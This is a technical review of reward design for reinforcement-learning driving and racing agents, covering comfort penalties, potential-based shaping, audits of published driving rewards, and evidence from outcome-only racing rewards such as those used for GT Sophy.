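At the fixed target speed, the car would be close to sliding in the tightest bend and needlessly slow in the widest. Each comfort term avoids this with a single formula. Choosing between them requires measurements of what people accept, because both work equally well mathematically.

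The derivation leaves out braking before the bend, which matters when bends are short. It also leaves out grip. On ice with μ = 0.1, the tyres can supply only about 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so a car that aims for 2 m/s² will leave the road. The comfort term adapts to the shape of the road but not to its surface. Unless the designer adds a term for grip, the agent still has to learn about ice from the penalty for leaving the road.

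### Fixed penalties and large violations

A designer might subtract a fixed number of points for each time step above a limit, instead of using a penalty that grows with acceleration. This is easy to explain and to match to a regulation, but it works badly for cars well above the limit.

On the same 20-metre bend, the centre line is 31.4 metres long, the lateral acceleration limit is 3 m/s², and the car loses one point for each 0.1-second step over the limit. At 8 metres per second, its lateral acceleration is 3.2 m/s², just over the limit, and it loses 39 points in the 3.9 seconds it takes to get through the bend. At 12 metres per second, its lateral acceleration is 7.2 m/s², but it loses only 26 points because it gets through in 2.6 seconds.

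Whether the agent crosses the limit at all depends on the cost of time. Call the time cost per step q, the penalty per step p and the highest speed within the limit v₀. Over the same distance, driving at a higher speed v costs (q + p)/v, compared with q/v₀ at the limit. Staying within the limit is cheaper if

p > q(v/v₀ − 1)

On a dry road, grip allows 13.3 metres per second in this bend, and v₀ is 7.7. A penalty above 0.72q therefore keeps the car within the limit. With a smaller penalty, the reward is highest when the car drives as fast as the tyres allow, because above the limit the reward keeps rising with speed. So a penalty set even slightly too low results in a car that drives far over the limit, on the verge of sliding.

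Penalising the square of the excess removes the problem. In the same example, the penalty is 1.6 points at 8 metres per second and about 460 at 12. According to the 2024 review, published rewards mostly penalise speeding more heavily the larger the excess. The 2025 junction reward instead deducts one point for every step in which the car breaks a traffic rule, such as a speed limit, however large the violation.

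### Following a line first and exploring later

Racing engineers can compute good paths and speed profiles, so a designer can put these into the reward and the agent doesn't have to find them. The gain depends on how the reward uses the path. In 2021, Evans and colleagues compared two kinds of reward, each with both the centre line and the minimum-curvature line. The first rewarded speed along the line and penalised distance from it, and switching to the minimum-curvature line cut the lap time from 9.5 to 8.5 seconds. The second rewarded only progress along the line, and the same switch raised the lap time from 8.5 to 9.6 seconds. With obstacles on the track, the first reward still gave faster laps on the minimum-curvature line, but the agent completed 94.3% of laps instead of 99.9%.

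Their later method, trajectory-aided learning, is the one that taught agents to slow for corners by comparing their actions with a conventional planner's. The planner follows the racing line, and the agent's reward at each step is

1 − |v_agent − v_planner| − |δ_agent − δ_planner|

where δ is the steering angle. The researchers multiply this by 0.2 and do not let it fall below zero. The agent also earns 1 point for finishing a lap and loses 1 for crashing. After training, it drives from laser scans alone and no longer needs the planner or a map.

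Evans and colleagues compared agents on four tracks at speeds of up to 6 metres per second. Agents with the planner-based reward completed more than three quarters of laps on every track, while those with a centre-line reward completed fewer than a quarter on three of the four. The gap was smaller in an earlier test on one of those tracks, where the planner-based agents completed 60% of laps and the centre-line agents 50%. The centre-line agents had learned to slide through bends. The angle between where the car pointed and where it moved regularly exceeded 15 degrees, but the simulator's tyre model is accurate only up to about 8. The planner-based agents stayed within about 10 degrees. Here the planner-based reward discouraged sliding that would probably have worked badly on real tyres.

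However, an agent rewarded for copying a planner gains nothing by driving better than the planner. Leng and colleagues' 2026 method addresses this in two stages. For the first 200,000 of 250,000 training steps, the agent earns reward for matching the position, heading and speed of a minimum-curvature racing line. For the last 50,000, the target speed becomes the highest speed the car can reach, and the rewards for position and heading remain. The agent can then try to drive faster than the racing line's original speed profile.

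In simulation on the Berlin Formula E track, this agent averaged 53.9 seconds per lap, compared with 64.2 for a conventional controller and 62.4 for an agent trained with trajectory-aided learning. Agents that switched to exploring after 100,000 or 150,000 steps ended up slower, apparently because they had not yet learned to follow the line reliably. Waiting until step 220,000 left too little time to explore.

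When the researchers removed the guidance from the reference line, the lap time rose to 115.3 seconds. This is strong evidence that a reference line helps when training is short, but much weaker evidence that an agent needs one, because this agent trained for only 250,000 steps, while Rothenhäusler and colleagues gave their agents two billion for road traffic. Some of the agent's speed advantage over the conventional controller may exist only in simulation, because the simulator's tyres respond linearly and so do not lose grip gradually near the limit as real tyres do.

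### Choosing which discomfort to penalise

A reward term that addresses one passenger complaint may miss another. Motion sickness comes mainly from slow changes in acceleration, below about 0.5 cycles per second, but a jerk penalty is larger for fast changes. If acceleration swings by 1 m/s² either way, jerk peaks at 1.3 m/s³ when the cycle repeats every five seconds and at 12.6 m/s³ when it repeats twice a second, though the faster shaking causes far less nausea.

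Rajesh, Zheng and Shyrokau (2023), in *Comfort-Oriented Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a reward term specifically for motion sickness. Their basic reward has the same form as in the derivation above, penalizing travel time plus the squared acceleration summed over the drive. For one of two agents, they first filtered the acceleration to keep mainly the frequencies that cause sickness, 0.02 to 0.25 cycles per second for sideways motion and 0.15 to 0.25 for speeding up and slowing down. They continued the calculation for 30 seconds after each drive ended because the filters respond slowly.

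Over 10,000 random roads with a single turn, the agent with the filters scored 9.6% lower on the filtered measure of discomfort than the agent without them (17.73 compared with 19.61). Its average travel time was 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.78. In one example, it slowed to 6.4 metres per second for the bend and reached 11.5 on the straights, while the other agent stayed between 7.0 and 9.7. It braked and accelerated more but had less sideways motion at the frequencies that matter for comfort. A reward that penalised all acceleration equally would not have produced this style of driving.

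No passengers rated these rides, so the 9.6% is an improvement in a calculated score, not a measured reduction in nausea. The drives were also very short, and people usually take much longer to become sick. At 0.2 cycles per second, a ten-second drive contains only two cycles.

Because the reward was an explicit formula, Rajesh and colleagues could also give it to a conventional optimiser, which found smoother plans than the learning agent for two real roundabouts. At equal travel times, the agent's results were 6% to 14% worse. Since both used the same reward, this part of the shortfall came from the learning. On the second roundabout, three drives by human volunteers scored better than even the optimiser, perhaps because the optimiser could only plan paths from a limited family of curves.

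### Jittery control and remedies outside the reward

A learned policy computes each action from its latest observation, so a slight change in that observation can produce a large change in steering. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their planner-trained agent acted less smoothly than the planner it was copying. In Leng and colleagues' tests, an agent trained by the same method zigzagged through a series of bends and lost speed when it had to brake partway through to correct its course. The agent would have received more reward by steering steadily, but it had not learned to do so in training.

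Engineers can make the policy's actions smoother without changing the reward. One method, action-smoothness regularisation, adds a penalty to the calculation that updates the policy. The penalty grows when the policy gives different actions for two consecutive observations, or for an observation and a slightly altered copy of it. The return still measures only how well the car drives. But if the penalty is too strong, the policy may become slow to steer around a sudden obstacle.

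Another option is to give the agent less direct control. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing*, kept a classical steering rule that aims for a point on the racing line a certain distance ahead. The car weaves on the straights if that distance is too short and cuts corners if it is too long. The agent chooses only the distance and how strongly the car steers towards the point. A filter combines 20% of each new choice with 80% of the previous setting, so after five steps the setting has moved about two thirds of the way to a new value. Because the filter acts on the settings and not on the steering angle, the rule can still respond at once when the car drifts off the line. In simulation and on a real one-tenth-scale car, the method gave faster laps and smoother steering than fixed settings. The agent of Rajesh and colleagues has even less opportunity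 to jitter, because it chooses a few points for the whole road in advance and a smooth curve connects them.

With constraints, a designer chooses limits instead of penalty weights. Leng and colleagues set limits on the average levels of two signs of instability, turning too fast for the available grip and sliding sideways. Training gradually raises the weight of a penalty while the car exceeds the corresponding limit and lowers it while the car is within the limit. On the Berlin track, these constraints roughly halved the rate of sideslip violations but slowed the average lap from 46.1 to 53.9 seconds. Some violations remained because the constraints apply to averages, not to each moment. Another agent with constraints but no racing line had far fewer sideslip violations, though it took 104.6 seconds per lap.

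### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the most laborious part of this approach, which is writing the reward terms and adjusting their weights. They can also account for some expectations that people leave unstated. Ma and colleagues asked for an agent that would win races, obey the rules of motorsport and show good sportsmanship. OpenAI's GPT-4o used this request to write ten candidate reward functions per round. The researchers trained agents on five of them, and a second model compared the agents' driving from video and recorded data. One of the researchers then described the best agent's faults, and GPT-4o revised that agent's reward function. After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent for longer.

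In all ten runs of this procedure, the final agent's time off the track and in contact with other cars stayed within limits based on GT Sophy's own driving. In three runs, the agent also finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model, GPT-4o, supplied the feedback instead of a person, only three of ten agents stayed within the limits, and one beat GT Sophy. Current models are far better than GPT-4o, so this gap may have narrowed.

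The request did not mention smoothness, yet 91% of the 200 reward functions the language model wrote included a term against jerky or unnatural movements. In 55% of cases, it also rewarded the car for staying near the centre line, which is rarely the fastest path through a bend. The weights were harder to get right than the terms. By changing only the weights, the researchers could make almost any of the reward functions agree closely with the best one on recorded drives. But when they retrained an agent with weights adjusted in this way, it finished higher and collided more.

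Hazra and colleagues relied more heavily on human judgement. In their system, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions per generation for a simulated car. Ten people compared 30- to 40-second videos of the drives and ticked boxes for what they liked or wanted improved. GPT-4 then altered single terms of successful rewards, such as the one for smoothness, or combined the best terms of two rewards. After seven generations, a new group of people compared the best drives. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, the winning agent scored 1575, a human driver 1586, and an agent with an expert-written reward 1397. By these scores, viewers would prefer the winning agent to the one with the expert-written reward about 74% of the time.

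The winning reward did not work well in heavy traffic. An agent trained with it in a busier setting lasted an average of 135 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 71 for the expert reward, while the human driver completed all 1,000. The raters also watched the driving on a screen, so they could see a car swerve or brake late but could not feel its acceleration. A reward based on their choices may therefore not account for passengers' discomfort.

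## What audits of hand-written driving rewards have found

Designers can check a written reward before any car moves, but they often don't. Knox and colleagues audited published driving rewards in a paper that first appeared in 2021 and came out in a journal in 2023. They collected 19 publications from 2017 to 2020, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten of these, they reconstructed the reward function in detail, usually by writing to the designers. They then applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

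| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping that could change the best policy? | 13 of 19 publications used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept only a reasonable risk of collision? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- to 17-year-old's |
| Does it contain loopholes that an agent could learn? | No blatant ones, one subtle one |
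| Does it leave out outcomes that matter? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Does the publication describe the task completely? | 1 of 10 did |

### Crashing or staying parked

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. This comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

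One of the seven rewards was for a simulated car at a roundabout. At 5 metres per second, the car gains 5 points every tenth of a second, minus a time penalty of 0.1 points. It loses 1 point for leaving the lane and 10 for a collision, which is about what it gains in a fifth of a second of driving. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 125 metres, so a car that crashes halfway has driven for 12.5 seconds and ends with 601.5 points. A car that stays parked for the 50 seconds allowed gets only the time penalty and ends with −50.

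The third check asks how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose the car can stay parked or set out on a drive that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash. The two options have the same expected return G when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

which gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Isele and colleagues designed one of the two rewards that passed the second check. It is for a car crossing a junction. The car loses 0.01 points for each 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. The audit assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds.

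- A successful crossing takes 20 steps and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- A car that stays put until the 20-second time limit loses 0.01 points 100 times and returns −1.

So p is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. Driving earns more reward than waiting once the car completes about five crossings per crash, or one collision every 110 metres. This threshold depends somewhat on the assumptions. With no penalty for waiting, it would be one collision every 260 metres, which is still far too lenient.

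The other reward that passed was for a car driving through crowds. Its collision penalty, which grows with the square of the speed, is the same as in the 2021 example in the background section. It was the strictest of the nine rewards, but it still allows one collision per kilometre. That is about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Their estimate is rough, since they multiplied the age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37 to allow for alcohol. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

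The collision penalty in the junction reward would have to be about 180,000 points, instead of 10, to set the standard at 2,000 kilometres per collision. A designer might worry that an agent trained with such a penalty would learn never to move, because it crashes often early in training. The audit suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that already drives fairly well.

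### The car that kept to the middle of the track

The 13 publications that used reward shaping gave rewards for behaviour such as overtaking, steering straight ahead or staying near the centre of the lane. Such behaviour is usually, but not always, part of good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the only team among those audited in detail to discuss the harm that shaping can do. Their agent drove in a realistic rally game, using only the camera image and its speed. An earlier reward, speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle α between the car and the road, had not stopped cars from sliding along the guard rail, which runs parallel to the road. The researchers therefore subtracted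 the distance d from the middle of the road:

R = v(cos α − d)

On one track, the new reward reduced collisions with objects from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre. It also reduced the average speed from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h, and the cars did not learn to take bends on the inside.

This is because a car one metre from the centre earns nothing at any speed under the formula, if d is in metres, and a car farther out loses more points the faster it goes. In the 20-metre bend of the earlier examples, the widest arc is 3 metres from the centre line at its start, middle and end. A car has enough grip to go faster on that arc, but it still earns more reward on the centre line. More exploration would not help, because an agent that tried the faster path would score worse and give it up.

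The reward may not be the whole explanation, since Jaritz and colleagues also blamed their network's inability to anticipate. They tried a version that penalised distance from the centre only once the car had left the road, which would have allowed the racing line that the usual centre penalty ruled out. Of their three new rewards, this one performed worst in training, probably because it gave the agent less to learn from while it was on the road.

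### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer can avoid this trade-off with a particular form of shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

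[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel out, however long the drive. If the potential is zero once the drive has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This shifts the return of every drive from the same starting state by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. The agent may still learn faster because it gets feedback at every step. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy score highest in some tasks.

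An invented example shows the difference for speed. A car travels at 10 metres per second, earns 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 0.1 points per second. It can arrive in 10 seconds, or in 20 if it first does an extra lap of a roundabout. The rewards are not discounted.

| Extra reward | Return, direct | Return, with extra lap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.02 points per m/s of speed, every second | 11.0 | 12.0 |
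| Shaping with a potential of 0.02 points per m/s | 8.8 | 7.8 |

The plain speed reward adds a point every lap, so the best policy is to circle forever. Circling at a steady speed earns nothing with the potential, because the car gains points by speeding up and loses them by slowing down.

The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017 comes close to this form. It adds 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained and subtracts the same for each km/h lost. Accelerating from a standstill to 60 km/h earns 3 points in total, no matter how often the car brakes on the way. But a car that crashes at 60 km/h keeps its 3 points, because the potential does not return to zero at the end of the drive. Several other rewards in the audit gave points for speed at every step.

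The reward for Jaritz's cars could have used a potential that falls with distance from the centre. A car would then lose points as it moved outwards before a bend and regain them as it moved back, so it would not be penalised overall for taking the racing line.

However, this kind of shaping cannot express what a designer wants for its own sake. A comfort term in this form would also cancel out, leaving the best policy as harsh as before, so a designer who values a smooth ride in itself has to make comfort part of the goal.

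### Tuning by trial and error

In trial-and-error design, the designer trains an agent, watches it drive, adjusts the reward and starts again. This catches obvious loopholes, which may be why the audit found none. But the resulting reward may work well only with the algorithm and training time that the designer used.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a small grid world. The agent has 200 steps and must avoid hunger for as many of them as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. Each reward is a set of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then repeated the training and ranking with a different discount factor or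 learning rate.

The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the researchers compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, agents stayed fed for an average of about 232,000 of a million training steps under one algorithm and 107 under another.

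Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for this task. Just over half submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least some grid layouts. Most participants had rated how good each situation was, without considering that rewards add up over time. One gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A speed reward has the same flaw if a car can keep collecting it by circling a roundabout.

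Twenty-two participants wrote rewards that worked at least in easy layouts. Fifteen of them had tried and rejected a reward that clearly outperformed their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test, because a participant may never have used that algorithm. A grid world is also much simpler than driving. Still, the experiments are a reason for caution about comparing driving rewards with only one learning algorithm.

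### What a driving policy attends to

Changing the reward can alter which parts of the scene a policy uses, even if its test results barely change. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents with the same network design and training data from real traffic. The first was penalised only for colliding, leaving the road or running a red light. The second also earned points for progress and lost some for leaving its route. The third agent's reward added terms for comfort, speeding and coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

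The network assigns attention weights, which add up to 100%, to 280 pieces of input. Points along the planned route received 7.1% of the first agent's attention, 33.5% of the second's and 16.4% of the third's. Other road users received 4.2% of the second agent's attention and 5.6% of the third's. In 16 of 26 traffic scenes, the third agent's attention to them was also higher while there was no danger. Yet the three rewards led to similar accuracy on the driving benchmark, between 96.7% and 97.4%.

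The study cannot show which term caused which change, because the third reward added several terms at once. The researchers analysed only one trained agent per reward, and the first agent in only three scenes. Attention weights are also an uncertain guide to what determines a policy's decisions. The results are best treated as a possible test for designers. If a term meant to make the car watch other traffic has no effect on attention, the term may not be working.

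### Whether practice has improved

These three rewards come from V-Max, a training framework published in 2025. The second reward fails the audit's second check, as seven of the nine older rewards did. It gives a car 0.2 points for each step of progress and deducts 1 for a collision. In a full 80-step scene, a car that crashes halfway through collects 40 × 0.2 − 1 = 7 points, while a parked car collects none.

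The third reward also gives 0.2 points for each comfortable step. If a parked car counts as comfortable, it scores 16 points, compared with at most 15 for the crash, so this reward passes. But a successful drive scores about 32 points, so setting out would score higher on average than staying parked even if four out of five drives ended in a crash.

Failing the check does not mean that a trained agent will crash. None of the second agent's 50 test drives ended early, because a capable driver gets more reward by continuing than by hitting something. The danger arises when the only safe choice is to stop and wait.

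In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues published the main later review of driving rewards and found many of the same weaknesses. Most of the publications they reviewed simply added up their reward terms, nine had no comfort term, and none adapted the reward to the driving context. The reviewers found only one method for validating rewards, the list of eight checks, and they considered it impractical to look for loopholes by hand in a task as complex as driving. They did not calculate returns for crashed and parked cars, so their review cannot show whether that fault has become rarer.

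Examples from 2026 are mixed. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still rewards speed at every step and penalises distance from the lane centre. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets its collision penalty high enough to outweigh all other objectives, which is the kind of reasoning recommended in the audit.

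Some descriptions of rewards have improved. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) includes a table of the formula and weight range for each reward term. But when Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed the reward of an earlier system called Gigaflow, they could not be sure how it handled stop lines, because the Gigaflow paper contains conflicting statements. Their own reward still includes a term for driving near the centre of the road. Some designers have become more careful, but there is little sign that the field as a whole has.

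### The designers' reply

Supporters of written rewards can answer that most of these faults can be fixed within reward design. A designer can increase a collision penalty, turn a speed reward into a potential, or report the true return separately from the shaped one. Knox and colleagues also call for better-designed rewards rather than an end to reward design, and say they do not want to condemn earlier work.

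*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated check of how a reward ranks drives. An expert chooses the better recorded attempt at a task in each of several pairs, and a score from −1 to 1 measures how well the reward agrees with those choices. If the reward agrees on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on the other 3, with no ties, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

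Eleven practitioners used the same 15 pairs to tune eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing, but only some of them saw the score. Agents trained with that group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the others, though both groups were very small. Tuning was still laborious. Participants with the score changed the weights 44 times on average, and those without it 50 times.

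*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) presents ways to compute rewards that speed up learning without changing the best policy. However, part of this work requires the designer to already know the best policy, and someone designing a reward for driving does not.

Other problems concern what people want, and better tools cannot settle them. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. A reward for the share of the route covered gives both the same expected score, but the researchers would much rather have the second taxi. They suggest expressing every outcome in money so that designers no longer need arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation already puts a figure on the risk of death, valuing a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. To price late but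 safe braking, a designer would have to find out what passengers would pay to avoid it.

Many designers had used shaping and low collision penalties because their agents learned too slowly without them. The audit left open whether agents can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks, and Knox and colleagues called for experiments to show that they can.

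## The case for rewarding only the outcome: evidence from racing

If a car earns reward for getting round a track and loses it for leaving the track, the designer doesn't have to specify a speed for each bend. The grip, the shape of the track and the car's engine and brakes determine which speeds and paths make the most progress. An agent that tries enough of them can find good ones, including some its designer would not have thought of. A target speed or a centre-line penalty builds any mistakes the designer made in choosing it into the agent's goal.

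*MicroRacer* (Asperti and Del Brutto, 2022) makes this argument to students. Its simple racing environment rewards only speed and penalises leaving the track or driving too slowly. The paper warns that hand-made rewards can bias agents towards worse strategies. Most other racing researchers reward progress along the track, which has nearly the same effect as rewarding speed.

### How a reward for progress teaches braking

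Lap time is hard to learn from because the agent would get one number after several hundred steps, with no sign of which steps had slowed it down. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021) therefore rewarded progress instead. At each step they found the point on the track's centre line closest to the car, and rewarded the distance this point had moved along the line since the previous step. The car does not have to stay near the centre line to earn this reward.

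Over one lap, this reward adds up to the length of the track, however slow the lap. A faster car does better because it starts the next lap sooner and because discounting favours early progress. For one of their cars, Fuchs and colleagues used ten steps a second and a discount factor γ of 0.98. A car that holds 50 metres per second forever gains 5 metres per step, so its return is 5/(1 − 0.98) = 250. At 40 metres per second, the return is 200.

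The agent connects braking with its later benefit through value estimates. A value estimate is the agent's current guess of the return it can still collect from a given state. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the state it has just left towards

reward for the step + γ × value estimate for the new state

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a bend that is safe at 10 metres per second. Each step lasts one second, and the brakes can reduce the car's speed by up to 5 metres per second in each step. The car earns 1 point for every 10 metres it travels. If it enters the bend too fast, it leaves the track and the drive ends. Suppose also that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and that the agent has already learned to expect another 10 points after entering the bend at 10 metres per second.

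1. At first, the agent does not know what braking leads to. Braking earns 1.75 points in the first step and holding speed earns 2, so the agent holds its speed and leaves the track.
2. In a later trial, it happens to brake in both steps. After the first step it is 12.5 metres from the bend at 15 metres per second. The second step earns 1.25 points and brings it safely to the bend. The agent raises its estimate for the state between the two steps to 1.25 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.25.
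3. Braking in the first step is now worth 1.75 + 0.9 × 10.25 = 10.98. Holding speed leaves the car too close to the bend to slow down in time, so it is worth at most 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.80. The agent now prefers to brake.

Braking too early is worth less under the same estimates. At 50 metres from the bend, holding speed for one more step is worth 11.88, while braking at once is worth about 11.5.

In this example the information had to travel back two steps, compared with 24 for the late braking in the earlier 20-metre bend. If each correction reaches back only one step, the agent needs at least 24 corrections for that bend. When Wurman, Barrett and colleagues trained GT Sophy (*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, 2022), they added up the actual rewards from seven steps before relying on an estimate, so four corrections would be enough. This worked much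 better than one-step corrections.

### Speeds and paths that nobody wrote down

Fuchs and colleagues trained agents in a racing game with realistic physics. Each agent received the car's speed and acceleration, the distance to the edge of the track in 13 directions and the curvature of the track ahead. It was given no racing line and no human driving to copy. Eighty simulated cars practised at once, and after 56 to 73 hours, or about 950,000 kilometres, the agent was faster than every human in the comparison.

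On the first track, the agent's best lap took 75.91 seconds, compared with 76.06 for the best of 52,303 human players. The agent was also faster than the best human by 0.04 seconds with a slower car on the same track, and by 0.62 seconds on a harder track. It had learned to take bends on a wide arc like the one calculated earlier, and it began to slow about 100 metres before a hairpin.

GT Sophy learned to get round a track within hours and was faster than 95% of players after a day or two, then spent at least nine more days gaining tenths of a second. In time trials on three tracks, it beat three of the world's top players by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. One of them, Igor Fraga, often braked later than GT Sophy but could not take the corner as fast, and lost time overall. Another, Valerio Gallo, improved his best lap from 114.47 to 114.18 seconds after seeing the agent's path. A reward based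 on the best drivers' habits would have left out whatever these drivers learned from GT Sophy.

The physics of a game are the same on every lap, but *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023) trained a real one-tenth-scale car in corridors and outdoors, usually for less than 20 minutes. The reward was the car's speed towards the next checkpoint, with penalties for collisions and getting stuck, and the weights were the same on every course. On a small indoor course with two hairpins, a person first drove a slow lap of 17 seconds to mark the route. The agent got down to 10.9 seconds. A person driving by the car's camera took 11.1 seconds, while one who could watch the car from outside took 7.3.

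On a slippery tiled floor, the car learned to drift into bends. Outdoors, it learned to keep to paths and short grass because tall grass slowed it down. A designer would have had to measure the grip of the tiles and the drag of the grass to write suitable speeds and paths into a reward. This is the best evidence in the group that exploration can find speeds and paths that suit the surface, since neither the researchers nor a simulator supplied them.

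An agent can also learn to adjust to different vehicles, provided it practises with them. When Fuchs and colleagues reduced the tyre grip after training, their agent took the three sharpest bends too aggressively and touched the outer edge. In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on four set-ups of a simulated Lexus racing car: standard, less front grip, less rear grip, and more grip at both ends. They told the agent which set-up it was driving. It beat a professional driver's best lap in all four, by 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. Its braking points shifted by up to 3 metres between the standard car and the one with more grip, and by up to another 3 metres for the car with less front grip. It also completed a lap with each of 100 new combinations of front and rear grip within the range it had practised.

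### What a crash has to cost

The agents that Fuchs and colleagues rewarded only for progress did not learn to brake. They ground along the walls in sharp curves, because touching a wall in this game slows the car but does not end the drive. The time lost afterwards also counted for less than it should have, because with a discount factor of γ = 0.98, a reward five seconds away has only 36% of its full weight.

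When the penalty for touching the wall was fixed, the agent either ignored it or braked to a standstill and stayed there, depending on the size of the penalty. The researchers succeeded with a penalty proportional to the square of the speed. Halving the speed before an impact cuts this penalty to a quarter, so braking is worthwhile even when it comes too late to avoid the wall.

To discourage shortcuts, GT Sophy's designers also withheld the progress reward while the car was off the track and added a penalty that grew with its speed there. Without this penalty, the agent broke the track limits on far more laps but lapped more slowly.

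*Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues, 2026) drops the collision penalty. In simulation, touching the edge of the track ends the drive, so a car that crashes loses all the reward it would still have earned. The agent steers a one-tenth-scale car without a map, using 170 distance measurements. At each step it earns 5T² points, where T is the throttle setting from 0 to 1. It can keep the throttle open only on a path that does not force it to slow down, so a good line earns more reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, full throttle forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 points.

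The researchers compared this reward with two variants over ten laps on the training track and on two new tracks. The table gives the average lap times.

| Reward | Training track | First new track | Second new track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared throttle | 52.3 s | 33.5 s | 23.6 s |
| Throttle, not squared | 52.9 s | 34.7 s | 25.1 s |
| Squared throttle and a collision penalty | 53.6 s | 37.5 s (one lap only) | No laps completed |

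Squaring makes half throttle worth a quarter as much as full throttle instead of half as much, which strengthens the incentive to find a path that needs no slowing. Sivashangaran and colleagues explain the third row by saying that a collision penalty makes the agent timid. But the penalty was only 1 point, and a car at full throttle already lost about 500 points by crashing, so the best policy should hardly have changed. The comparison also appears to rest on one training run per reward, so chance may account for much of the gap. The experiment does show that an agent can learn to avoid crashes without a separate penalty if a crash ends the drive.

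Strictly speaking, this rewards an action rather than an outcome, because the throttle is one of the agent's own controls. The car's wheelbase and steering range let it drive in circles about 1.6 metres across, and the track is about 2.5 metres wide. With enough grip, circling at full throttle would earn as much as the fastest possible lap. The agent did not learn to circle, and a real car it controlled lapped three unfamiliar tracks about 12% faster than a human driver. A reward for progress along the track would still be safer, since a circling car makes no progress.

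### Where exploration fell short

Subosits and colleagues' agent beat the professional while driving a different path. In the later part of the lap, it stayed closer to the inside edge, braked later and slowed down more. It gained time entering corners and lost some of it on the way out. The researchers then added a penalty for straying from the average path of the professional's recorded laps, making the penalty strictest where he had been most consistent.

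The agent's average lap time fell from 96.69 to 96.42 seconds. Its total reward also rose slightly, even though the new term could only subtract points. So a better path existed under the original reward, and the agent had not found it through exploration. The difference was only about 0.3% of the lap time, but it weakens the claim that an agent will find the best path if the reward allows it.

Agents can perform much worse with less training. Asperti and Del Brutto briefly trained agents with six learning algorithms in MicroRacer, on tracks with obstacles that changed every time. The most reliable algorithm finished an average of 69 of 100 test drives, while the two fastest finished only 38 and 37. Agents that completed more drives were usually slower, which the researchers suggest may reflect difficulty in learning when to accelerate. MicroRacer's cars are intentionally unrealistic, so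 these figures are weak evidence about actual driving, but they do show that a simple reward can be hard to learn from.

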